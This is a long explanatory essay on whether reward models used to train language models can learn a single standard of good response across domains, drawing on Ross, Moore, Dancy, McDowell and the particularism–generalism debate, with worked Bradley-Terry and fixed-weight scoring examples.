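# Is there one standard of good response for reward models to learn across all domains?

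## How reward models judge responses, and what a single standard would mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to prompts. Developers train it on judgements of which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, or to choose among several responses from a language model. The judgements come from particular domains, such as mathematics, medical advice or fiction, but the reward model may later be used on prompts from any domain. Using it outside the domains of its training data assumes that what makes a response good in one domain also makes it good in another. Moral philosophers have long debated a similar assumption, that right and wrong follow general principles.

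The assumption is open to doubt because readers judge a joke differently depending on what it replies to. Most would enjoy one in reply to a post about a cat that has learned to open the fridge, but wince at one in reply to someone whose father has just died. If someone asked whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, most readers would skip past an opening joke to get to the answer. A reward model has to score all three replies sensibly, perhaps after training only on judgements of replies to casual posts.

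### From pairs of responses to a score

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a judgement of which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public collection of 40,476 such pairs, judged by more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and the researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most. Developers usually keep only which response won, not by how much. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winner only has to be better than the other response, and both may be wrong.

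To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y), for a prompt x and a response y. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the verdicts:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the joke about the cat scores 2.1 and a plain reply ("Clever cat!") scores 0.9. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model gives the joke a 77% chance of being chosen. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator chose. This penalty is 0.26 if the annotator chose the joke and 1.46 if they chose the plain reply. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores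 come to reproduce the annotators' choices as closely as the network allows. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between them. For the same reason, scores on different prompts are not directly comparable.

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes, say, four replies about the cat, the reward model scores them 0.9, 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, and the user sees the reply that scored 2.1. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring replies, a method called rejection sampling. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used directly in training. A common algorithm, described in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. The four replies then get −0.14, 1.23,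 0.43 and −1.51. Training makes replies with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, while a penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

All of these methods pass on the reward model's mistakes. A reward model that has learned from casual posts to score jokes highly will select a joke when a developer uses it to choose among condolences. Lambert notes that sampling more replies helps only if the reward model can tell good replies from bad ones.

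### Why developers want judgement to transfer

Transfer means that a reward model judges responses accurately in a domain from which it had no training data. Developers want it mainly because judgements are expensive. In *Lecture 7*, which accompanies the textbook, Lambert puts one human preference judgement at one to ten dollars or more, and a smaller contract with a data vendor at about half a million dollars. Specialist domains add a further difficulty because few people are qualified to judge responses in them. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge scientific responses and software engineering experience to judge code.

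Judgements from a language model cost less than a cent each, by the same lecture's estimate, and they now make up much of the data in use. They shift the need for transfer to the judging model, which must itself be accurate in the new domain, and somebody has to check whether it is.

The hope that a general sense of quality could make up for scarce data goes back at least to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, added a stage to reward model training called preference model pre-training. They first trained models on millions of pairs drawn from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. Then they fine-tuned them on quite different tasks, such as judging summaries, picking the sensible continuation of a story and answering questions about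 ethics. With only 500 pairs from the new task, the extra stage clearly raised accuracy in models of more than about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones, and the gain shrank when 5,000 pairs were available.

This was encouraging, but it showed faster learning rather than transfer in the strict sense, because every model still received some pairs from the task it was tested on. A side result may matter more for the question of a single standard. Askell and colleagues used the website data to train some models to rank the better text above the worse, and others only to label the better text "good" and the worse "bad". The labelling models did better afterwards, by about 5% with 500 pairs and 2% with 5,000, which surprised some of the team. They suggested that a model trained on rankings has to "unscramble" them when the new task ranks things differently, whereas labelling teaches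 it to detect the relevant features without fixing an order among texts. An experiment with artificial data supported this explanation. If it is right, the ability to detect features carried over better than the ranking did.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the stricter test, allowing no examples from the target domain at any stage of training. The aim is to find out whether a reward model has learned something general or only the patterns of its source domain. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concludes that many reward models still perform poorly when the domain, the difficulty or the format of the responses changes.

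### Reasons and principles

Poor transfer could mean that a model has learned badly or that there was no common standard to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) covers most of the vocabulary philosophers have for separating these possibilities.

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against something, in this case a response. Its valence is the direction in which it counts, and its weight is how much it counts. Atomism is the view that a consideration which is a reason in one case is a reason with the same valence in every case. Holism is the opposing view that the same consideration can count for something in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to hold it back, or neither. Because holism claims only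 that such variation is possible, some considerations may still count the same way in every case.

Atomists can hold that when someone jokes to a bereaved person, being funny still counts in the joke's favour, but the hurt it causes counts against it far more. Holists can hold that the humour is no longer a reason at all, or that it is part of what is wrong with the reply. Both will judge the joke a bad reply, and a preference label records only that verdict. They can disagree about two replies that would hurt the person equally, one funny and one not, because an atomist who counts humour as a merit has to call the funny one slightly better.

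A separate dispute is whether sound evaluation depends on general principles. Generalists hold that it does, and particularists that it doesn't. Holism seems to favour particularism but doesn't settle the dispute, because a principle might determine when a reason counts for something and when it counts against it.

"Principle" is ambiguous too. A principle can serve as a standard, which explains why something is good or right, or as a guide, which helps someone decide. The encyclopedia gives an example from the stock market: "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is hopeless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is useful advice. One principle may do both jobs. The distinction matters when reading annotators' instructions. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators judging code to check for sufficient comments and an established coding style, and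 told those judging multilingual responses to penalise a reply in the wrong language. These guides differ, but a single standard could still explain both, perhaps that a reader should be able to use the response.

### Four forms a standard could take

Mathematically, the question is what kind of function r(x,y) would be if it scored every response correctly. Let φ_i(x,y) be how much of feature i the response y has as a reply to prompt x, and let w_i be that feature's weight.

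**Fixed weights.** r(x,y) = Σ w_i φ_i(x,y)

Atomism can be written as a weighted sum. Suppose funniness has weight +1 and hurt to the reader has weight −3. The joke about the cat is funny and hurts nobody, so it scores 1. The joke about the father is just as funny but hurtful, so it scores 1 − 3 = −2. Fixed weights can therefore give different verdicts on equally funny jokes, because the features depend on the prompt. But someone might still reject some of the results. The joke before the ibuprofen answer adds a full point, and the funnier of two equally hurtful condolences scores higher.

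**Weights that vary by a rule.** r(x,y) = Σ w_i(x) φ_i(x,y)

With varying weights, funniness might count +1 when the writer is being playful, −2 when the writer is grieving and 0 when the writer only wants information. This is holism, but generalists can accept it as long as somebody can state the rule that sets the weights. The contrast between fixed and varying weights is meaningful only if the list of features is settled beforehand. Otherwise, anyone can turn varying weights into fixed ones by redefining the features, so that "funny to a playful writer" and "funny to a grieving writer" become separate features, each with a constant weight. Some atomists do the same when they fold all the relevant context into one large "whole" reason. The encyclopedia reports a worry that reasons so large would seldom recur from one case to the next. The same worry applies to reward models, since what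 a model learns about a feature that occurs in only one domain doesn't help it judge responses in another.

**A function with no shorter statement.** r(x,y) = f(x,y)

On this view, responses have correct scores, but no list of features and weights reproduces them. The standard is not codifiable, meaning that no finite, usable set of principles states it in full. The definition includes "usable" because a trained network's parameters are a finite statement of the function it computes, but nobody could explain or check a verdict by reading billions of numbers.

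In a parallel debate, nearly all moral philosophers accept that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect, so some function from the non-moral facts to the moral verdicts must exist. Generalists and particularists generally agree that this function is not a principle, because it is a vast list of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, and explains nothing. By the same reasoning, a network that scored every response correctly would not prove the generalists right, because people might still be unable to state what it had learned. Particularists also face a difficulty, because the philosopher Selim Berker has argued that if no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes unclear what "counting in favour" of something means.

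**A separate function for each domain.** r(x,y) = r_d(x,y), where d is the domain

Banter, condolence and medical advice would each have its own standard, and these standards need not share features or weights. Each could still be simple enough to state briefly. But judgements about banter would not necessarily be evidence about condolence, so transfer would succeed only where two standards happened to overlap. A reward model would also need some way to tell which domain a prompt belongs to, which isn't always clear. For example, a daughter who asks for a funny story to tell at her father's funeral is asking for both comedy and help with grief.

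### One network can hold many standards

A developer can train one reward model for everything without committing to a single standard. The prompt is part of the network's input, so one network can compute a different function for each kind of prompt, including the separate functions r_d just described. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, relies on this ability. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response comes with three prompts, similar in meaning, for which it is the best of the four. A scorer that ignored the prompt would pick the same response every time and be right for three of the twelve prompts. A network that got all twelve right would have to rank the same four responses in at least four different orders. Those rankings may or may not follow from one rule, and the number of networks doesn't show which.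 A company could also run ten specialist networks that all apply the same standard.

Variation between domains also differs from variation between people. Two readers who disagree about whether the joke about the cat is funny differ within one domain. Variation between domains appears when the same reader welcomes the joke about the cat and rejects the joke about the father. The usual training method does not distinguish disagreement between annotators from uncertainty they all share. If 70% of annotators prefer the joke, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 0.85, the same as if every annotator were 70% sure. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that a single score compresses helpfulness, honesty and tone together with the annotator's psychology and culture. Whose preferences should count is a large question, separate from whether a given judge's standard stays the same across domains.

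In real data, differences between domains are hard to separate from differences between annotators, because different people usually judge different domains. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another for prompts in languages other than English. The first group's verdicts clustered around "better", and the second group's around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. They also discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, partly because such tasks looked too subjective, so the dataset shows less disagreement than there was. A reward model trained on data like these could learn a difference between two groups of annotators as if it were a difference between domains.

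## The view that the same reasons count the same way everywhere

Atomistic generalists think that the same considerations matter across moral cases and always count in the same direction. If this were also true of good responses, a reward model trained on replies to casual posts would have its best chance of judging condolences well. It would still have to balance the considerations differently in different cases, but it would not have to learn new ones.

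### Ross's short list of duties

In *The Right and the Good*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) listed seven "prima facie duties": keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring others. He did not claim the list was complete. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make the act a duty if it had no other morally significant features. Ross apologised for the name because such a feature is not strictly a duty.

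Ross compared these features to forces. Gravity tends to move a body in a certain direction, but the body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. In the same way, breaking a promise tends to make an act wrong, and relieving distress tends to make it right. If one act does both, its rightness depends on its whole nature. The tendencies don't vary. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area, and Ross thought that keeping a promise is likewise prima facie right, whatever else is true of the act.

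His best evidence is how people feel after breaking a promise for a good reason. Someone who misses an appointment with a friend to help at an accident has done the right thing, but still feels some compunction and owes the friend some amends. If the promise had stopped counting, they would owe nothing. Responses can show a similar pattern. Someone who wants a quick yes or no about ibuprofen may need a warning instead, and a good reply keeps the warning short because the request for brevity still counts, even though the need for a warning outweighs it.

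Ross thought that each consideration always counts in the same direction, but not always with the same weight. He held that promises, reparation and the return of services were especially binding, and that not harming people was more binding than helping them, but beyond this he saw no general rules for weighing. He compared reaching an overall verdict to judging a poem's beauty, which nobody deduces from a list of its merits and defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes him as a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty. In the earlier formulas, each weight w_i keeps its sign, but its size depends on the case and we can determine it only by judgement.

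He also had an account of how people learn the list. They see that one act of promise-keeping is prima facie right, then that another is, and eventually grasp that any such act would be, much as a child learns from pairs of matches and pairs of balls that two and two make four. Someone who learned this way could take the list into an unfamiliar domain but would have to weigh the reasons afresh. Askell and colleagues found that models trained to label text as good or bad adapted better than models trained to rank it, which is at least consistent with this.

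### One ultimate standard

Ross was arguing mainly against G. E. Moore, who held that right acts are those that produce the most good. On Moore's view, the total good produced is the only feature to score, and everything else matters as a means to it. Utilitarians who equate good with pleasure can accept that jokes sometimes help and sometimes hurt, but they are still atomists because they think pleasure always counts in favour and pain against. This one unchanging standard explains both verdicts, since the joke about the cat pleases its reader and the one about the father hurts its reader.

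Ross objected that this leaves out the particular relations between people, such as promiser to promisee or friend to friend. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, with all other consequences equal. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise, and Ross thought hardly anyone would agree. Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping promises strengthens general trust (a gain of x) and breaking them weakens it (a loss of y). Ross answered by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + x + y + z. Breaking the promise then produces 1,000 + x + z after the loss of trust, against 1,000 + x for keeping it. However small z is, the utilitarian has to say that the promise should be broken. Ross also gave the case of two dying men, alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody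 else's trust is at stake, but Ross thought the promise would still bind.

The argument relies on an intuition about what Ross called "what we really think", and a committed utilitarian can reject it. His other point, that a single standard still requires weighing, is harder to reject. Someone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure can only form an opinion about which is the greater good. A judge comparing a reply that teaches with one that amuses faces this choice, whether the criterion is "most good" or a list of seven duties.

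### Stating the whole reason

The main threat to atomism comes from examples in which a consideration seems to count in favour of something in one case and against it in another. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, explains these examples by distinguishing reasons from the conditions that affect them. In the encyclopedia's version of the joke example, a receptive audience is an "enabler" that allows a remark's humour to count in its favour. Offensiveness may be a "defeater" that stops the humour from counting, and an unduly sombre mood may be an "intensifier" that makes it count for more.

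Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have proposed that a consideration and the conditions it depends on are parts of one larger reason. On this account, "it's funny" is shorthand for the whole reason for the joke about the cat, which is that it is funny, its reader is in the mood for it and it mocks nobody's loss. The joke about the father is also funny but doesn't meet the other conditions, so the whole reason is absent and no reason has changed which way it counts. Hooker argues that Dancy's distinction is unnecessary and would not entail particularism even if it were sound. Ross had earlier treated pleasure in a similar way, counting it as good only when it is neither undeserved nor the exercise of a bad disposition.

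The defence works for any example because whole reasons contain so many facts, but this also exposes them to the worry about recurrence, which the encyclopedia credits to Price (2013). Whole reasons also fit badly with how people act, since someone who makes a joke because it is funny rarely has the full list of conditions in mind.

Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts about the context affect whether humour counts in a reply's favour. They can combine in 1,024 ways, so a reward model that learned each combination separately would have 1,024 cases to learn for humour alone. A dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, with its 40,476 pairs, would contain about 40 pairs for each case if every pair concerned humour and they were evenly spread. With twenty such facts there are more than a million combinations. Most would never appear in the data, and the model would have no basis for judging them.

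A good learner would notice that many of the combinations behave alike, but it would then be relying on a pattern in how each fact about the context changes the effect of humour. Dancy's terms "enabler" and "defeater" describe that pattern more directly than a list of whole reasons does.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Atomists can also make reasons more abstract instead of larger. In Dancy's example, if you lent me a book, that is usually a reason to give it back to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Crisp argues that returning the book is usually just, but not when you stole it, and that justice is an ultimate reason, one that doesn't rest on any further reason.

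Askell and colleagues use abstract criteria of this kind for AI assistants: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A joke can count for or against a reply, but it is hard to see how helpfulness could count against one. They also discuss whether all three criteria are needed. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and failing to do what is in a person's interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness are equivalent. The researchers keep the two separate because active harm is easier to distinguish from a withheld benefit in practice. They think honesty matters because people value it, either for its own sake or for its results, and that an aligned AI would presumably not be honest if people did not value honesty even on reflection.

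Ross also separated harming from failing to help, but he did so because he thought the duty not to harm was more binding. He derived the duty not to lie from an implicit promise people make when they enter a conversation, and that duty doesn't depend on whether the listener values honesty. Askell and colleagues' reasoning is therefore closer to treating their three criteria as practical guides to a single ultimate standard, the human good, even though the criteria look like a list in Ross's style.

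Philosophers call concepts such as honesty "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Kirchin (2003), in *Particularism, Generalism and the Counting Argument*, contrasts them with "thin" concepts such as goodness. Calling a man good praises him and conveys little else, while calling him honest also indicates how he behaves. The forum essay *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* classes helpful, honest and harmless as thin, abstract, universal notions that leave out richer values such as dignity and accountability. By Kirchin's definition, honesty is clearly thick, and the other two convey more than "good" does. The essay's criticism is more persuasive when applied to narrow tests, such as scoring honesty only by whether a model avoided factual falsehoods.

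### Whether thick features always count the same way

David McNaughton and Piers Rawling argue that at least the thick features associated with traditional virtues and vices always count in the same direction, for or against an action. They say of thick moral properties that "their counting is central to their being thick moral concepts". Crisp adds that a thoroughgoing particularist cannot explain why serious harm matters so often and the fact that it is Tuesday never does. Both arguments draw on the special place of justice and cruelty in moral thought, which a fixed direction would explain.

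Someone can accept that reasons at this level always count the same way without being a generalist about everything. *Particularism and Moral Theory* classes McNaughton, Rawling, Crisp and Raz as weak particularists about principles. One can believe that justice always favours an act while doubting that any principle lists, in non-moral terms, what makes acts just. For a reward model, the corresponding position would be that helpfulness always counts in a response's favour, but that no checklist captures what helpfulness is in every domain. The hard part of transfer would then be recognising helpfulness in a new domain.

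Dancy denies that even thick features always count the same way. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, he says, but that is no reason to do it. He adds that a cruel response can be just what a situation calls for. Kirchin gives the example of someone who needs to learn a lesson, where the cruelty might be part of what makes the response right. A generalist can reply that people who act cruelly for good reasons should still regret the cruelty. Kirchin agrees in some cases but sees no reason to think this holds in all of them. He also points out that a feature could matter often without always counting in the same direction, so the special place of thick features doesn't establish that their valence is fixed. Dancy's later position is fairly mild. He holds that very many thick features have a usual valence, and that when something is worse for being amusing or honest, something unusual in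 the situation is interfering.

Sandis (2021), in *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, accepts Dancy's examples but holds that they don't extend to character traits. Honesty remains a virtue in a person even though telling the truth may count against a particular act. A member of the resistance who lies to a Nazi officer at the door does not show a dishonest character by doing so, just as a glass that survives a fall onto a pillow has not been shown to be unbreakable. On this view, "be honest" is still good advice about what sort of person to become. But the view gives little support to a fixed weight on honesty in a reward model, because a reward model scores individual responses, and a response is much more like an act than a character.

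Rebecca Stangl's position falls between Dancy's and that of McNaughton and Rawling. On her view, an act's kindness or courage can favour it, count against it or be irrelevant, but if an act is vicious in some respect, that always counts against it. A scoring system built on this view would always subtract points for cruelty but would award points for kindness only in the right circumstances. Dancy's and Kirchin's remarks on cruelty directly challenge the claim that cruelty always counts against an act. The wider disagreement continues. The conference announcement *Virtues, Thick Concepts and the Tension* (2026) is about the conflict between virtues, which philosophers usually treat as good by definition, and thick concepts, whose value seems to vary.

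### Adding up scores with fixed weights

An engineer can build atomism with fixed weights directly, by having a model score each response on several attributes:

r(x,y) = w_1 × helpfulness + w_2 × honesty + w_3 × harmlessness

A sum like this lets anyone see why one response beat another, and it lets a developer adjust a weight without retraining the attribute scorers. But it goes further than Ross, who fixed only whether each reason counts for or against an act. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles* that the priority of the three criteria should depend on context. That is compatible with Ross's view, because a criterion can have lower priority and still count in the same direction.

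*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticises a common form of argument, of which James Rachels had given a famous example. One man drowns his young cousin. Another, who had planned to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objected that this argument assumes that any factor that matters must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That assumption depends on treating an act's moral status as a sum of separate, fixed contributions. If factors interact, the difference between killing and letting die could matter greatly in one pair of cases and not at all in another. For the same reason, an experimenter who adds a joke to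 one reply and records the change in its score has measured the effect of humour only in that context.

An example shows how a fixed-weight score can go wrong. Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of replies to medical questions, each with one confident reply and one hedged reply. In 90 pairs both replies are correct, and annotators choose the confident one because it is clearer. In the other 10 both are wrong, and annotators choose the hedged one because it is less likely to mislead. The developer fits a score with one weight for correctness and another for confidence. Correctness cancels out within each pair, so the best-fitting weight for confidence is about 2.2, the number whose sigmoid is 0.9. If other data have set the weight for correctness at 3, the scores are as follows.

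| Reply | Fixed-weight score | Rank by score | Annotators' rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and confident | 5.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and hedged | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.0 | 4 | 3 |

The score ranks the most dangerous reply above a less dangerous one, and no other fixed weight for confidence would rank both pairs correctly. A positive weight misranks the wrong replies, a negative weight misranks the correct ones, and a weight of zero produces two ties. The developer might not notice, because the score agrees with the annotators on 90% of the pairs. But if the developer used it on harder questions, where both replies were wrong in 90% of pairs, agreement would fall to 10% even though the annotators' standard had not changed.

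An atomist can fix the score by replacing confidence with a better feature, such as whether the confidence is deserved. This feature is +1 for a confident correct reply, −1 for a confident wrong one and 0 for a hedged one. With weights of 3 for correctness and 1 for deserved confidence, the four replies in the table score 4, 3, −1 and 0, which matches the annotators' order.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that a repair of this kind is nearly always available. He traces the problem to what he calls naive additivity, the rule that the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. This rule fails because "X and X" is just X, so the value of X would have to equal twice itself, which is true only if it is zero. Brown's corrected rule avoids double counting by adding the value of X to the value of "if X, then Y". In the medical example, "if the reply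 is correct, it is confident" and "if the reply is wrong, it is confident" then have separate values. Brown shows that when parts can be this fine, adding their values can reproduce almost any ranking of the wholes.

So we can infer little about whether a reward model has the right standard from the fact that it adds up its scores. It matters far more whether the model can detect the features in a new domain. The original score depended only on a confident tone, which sounds much the same in medicine and in tax law, but scoring deserved confidence requires determining whether the answer is correct.

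## The view that judgement does not rest on principles

An atomist whose scoring rule goes wrong can look for a better feature, as the developer did when replacing confidence with deserved confidence. Particularists doubt that this search has to succeed and think good judgement doesn't depend on it. Jonathan Dancy developed the view in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), and summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He allows that there may be some true moral principles, but denies that moral thought needs a suitable supply of them. At best, he says, they are crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

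### Dancy's argument from holism

Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you know that a drug you took has swapped red and blue in your vision. The red appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue, and it is no longer any reason to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one outweighed by your knowledge of the drug.

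Ordinary reasons for action also vary with context. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. Dancy argues that it would be strange if moral reasons had a logic of their own, since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones. He concludes that holism holds for moral reasons too, so moral thought cannot depend on principles on which each feature always counts for an action or always counts against it. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, reports that Dancy has conceded one probable exception, the intentional infliction of undeserved pain.

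The step from ordinary reasons to moral ones is the easiest part of the argument to dispute, but the argument hardly depends on it when the question is which response is better. Brevity, clarity and humour are ordinary reasons for preferring a response, and few people would expect them to follow a special moral logic.

Dancy also asks how anyone could learn from one case that a feature counts the same way in every case. Ross thought people simply come to see this. The usual addition to his account is that a feature matters in a case if, as the only relevant feature, it would decide that case. Dancy replies that any feature would pass this test. Dropping the word "relevant" makes the test worse, because no act has only one feature. He compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match with nobody else on the field.

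Dancy's examples are less secure than this criticism. He says that the pleasure spectators take in a hanging makes the hanging worse. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, answers that sadistic pleasure may always count against an act and other pleasure always in its favour, so that each kind would have a fixed direction. He also considers whether even sadistic pleasure is a small merit, always cancelled by the injustice of a cruel person enjoying it. If so, the merit would never affect a verdict, and no collection of verdicts could settle who is right. Generalists can also accept all of Dancy's examples and still hold that principles govern when a feature counts for or against an act.

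### Conditions that change a reason's force

Besides enablers and defeaters (which he also calls disablers), Dancy has terms for conditions that strengthen or weaken a reason without removing it. All four kinds of condition can affect the joke about the cat.

| Fact about the situation | Dancy's term | Effect on the joke's humour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cat's owner can tell it is a joke | Enabler | It can count in the reply's favour |
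| The cat went missing an hour ago | Disabler | It no longer counts in the reply's favour |
| The owner has had a miserable week and wants cheering up | Intensifier | It counts for more |
| Six friends have already made the same joke | Attenuator | It counts for less |

None of these facts is itself a merit or a fault of the joke. For example, people don't praise a joke because its reader could tell it was one. Dancy makes the same point about promises. If I promised to do something, my promise is a reason to do it, and the fact that nobody forced me to promise allows it to be a reason. He therefore rejects the proposal to combine a reason and such conditions into one whole reason. He says the full list would guarantee that it contains a reason but would not itself be a reason, and he sees no ground for thinking that a reason needs such a guarantee.

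### Default reasons

If any fact can be a reason in a suitable context, particularists seem to put cruelty on a level with shoelace colour. Philosophers call this the flattening objection. Dancy answers that some considerations are reasons by default, and that we need a further explanation only when one of them doesn't count in its usual direction.

For example, giving the correct solution counts in a reply's favour by default. If it doesn't count, there will be an explanation, perhaps that the student asked for a hint. Beginning with the letter T has no default force, so an explanation is needed when it does count in a reply's favour. The user may have wanted an acrostic.

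*Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to prevent the flattening. It exempts only the most deflationary accounts, such as one that treats "pain is bad" as a reminder that pain has often been bad before and may well be again. Tuck (2025), in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, agrees that default reasons, like several other replies, fail to answer the objection, but he denies that particularists need to answer it. He argues that people only ever have to judge the situation they are in, which doesn't require knowing the shape of the whole landscape.

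Even a deflationary default would help a reward model, since it gives the model somewhere to start in an unfamiliar domain. But the disablers may be exactly what its training data lacked. A model could learn a sensible default in favour of humour from casual posts that include no cases of bereavement.

### McDowell on what a kind person knows

John McDowell (1979) reaches a similar conclusion in *Virtue and Reason* without relying on Dancy's argument from holism. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, something like a perceptual capacity. It has to include more than gentleness, because sparing one person's feelings would sometimes violate another person's rights, and a kind person can tell when the rights matter more. Nobody can therefore be fully kind without also being fair, and McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of one complex sensitivity.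 If he is right, an engineer could not train one scorer for kindness and another for fairness, each trained without regard to the other virtue, and expect the sum of their scores to match a good judge's verdict.

McDowell also denies that a virtuous person adds up considerations on each side. When courage requires someone to stay, the danger is no reason at all for the courageous person to leave, rather than a reason that is outweighed. McDowell says that the requirement "silences" the danger.

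McDowell thinks no one could write down what such a person knows. However subtle the rules, whoever wrote them would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even though they had not changed their mind. He takes this from Aristotle, who held that generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. In the longest section of the paper, he attacks the assumption that makes this hard to accept, which is that a person can be consistent only by following a rule that someone could state.

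McDowell's attack draws on an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. He then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits two rules:

- the nth number is 2n for every n;
- the nth number is 2n up to n = 500, and 1000 + 4(n − 500) after that.

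Telling a pupil to "add 2 each time" doesn't help if he understands the instruction in his own odd way. McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that pupils won't do this, but not because we have detected a rule inside them. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says our confidence rests on shared interests, feelings, senses of humour and ideas of what is similar to what. Even arithmetic depends on people finding it natural to continue in the same way, so the lack of a formula for kindness is no evidence that kind people are inconsistent.

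A reward model is in much the same position as the pupil. Any finite set of preference pairs fits indefinitely many scoring functions, which can rank responses to the next prompt differently. Which function training produces depends on the network's design and on what it has already learned from human writing. McDowell explains successful learning by "common human nature and shared forms of life". A network has not lived through childhood or bereavement, though it has been trained on many accounts of them. His argument does not guarantee that this training is enough for it to judge new cases as people would.

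McDowell's conclusion also applies only to exceptionless rules from which verdicts follow by deduction. Sukristiono (2025) points out in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, a defence of particularism, that this is what McDowell means by codification. McDowell's argument therefore does not count against Ross's duties or rules of thumb with exceptions. And if the point about rule-following applies to every concept, it is not a special problem for morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Kantians could "sleep easily" if their supreme principle were no worse off than a basic rule of logic.

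### Seeing which fact matters

McDowell replaces rules with an account of salience, meaning which fact about a situation stands out as the one to act on. Suppose someone is about to leave for a party when a friend in trouble needs comforting. A good person and a selfish one may know the same facts, but the good person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters and stays. On another evening, a different concern might rightly come first, and McDowell denies that anyone could rank the concerns in advance for every situation.

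Suppose a man asks which form he needs to close his late father's bank account. One annotator sees a question about a form, and another sees a man whose father has died. They could fill in the same checklist of facts about his message and still disagree about the best reply. A good reply probably names the form straight away and adds a few words of sympathy. But if his message had been mostly about his father's last weeks in hospital, with the form mentioned at the end, that reply would seem cold.

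In a 1981 paper, McDowell defended the related claim that evaluative concepts are "shapeless". Considerate replies may include a long letter, a one-word answer, a joke, and a message that tactfully doesn't mention someone's divorce. Described without evaluative words, they seem to have nothing in common that distinguishes them from inconsiderate ones. Someone who didn't understand the point of being considerate could study a list of them and still not know how to extend it.

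The weaker version of this claim is that the meaning of "considerate" doesn't include a descriptive test. This is plausible, but someone who knew which replies were considerate might still discover a descriptive pattern among them. The stronger version is that no such pattern exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that settling this would take more than reflection on concepts. Some generalists argue that nobody could learn a concept that had no pattern. A reward model works only from text, so if it picked out considerate replies in domains it had never seen, that would be some evidence against the stronger version, though it would not show that anyone could put the pattern into words.

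### Learning without extracting a rule

Particularists must explain how experience helps if it doesn't teach principles. Dancy considers this his critics' hardest question about rationality. For example, an adolescent who has never seen the use of tact might come to see its importance on one occasion and be more tactful from then on. A generalist can say that the adolescent has learned the principle that tact counts in an act's favour. Dancy says that the adolescent has learned what sort of difference tact can make, and so what to look for next time. On his view, the fact that something mattered in one case is a reason to check whether it matters in another, but doesn't show that it must.

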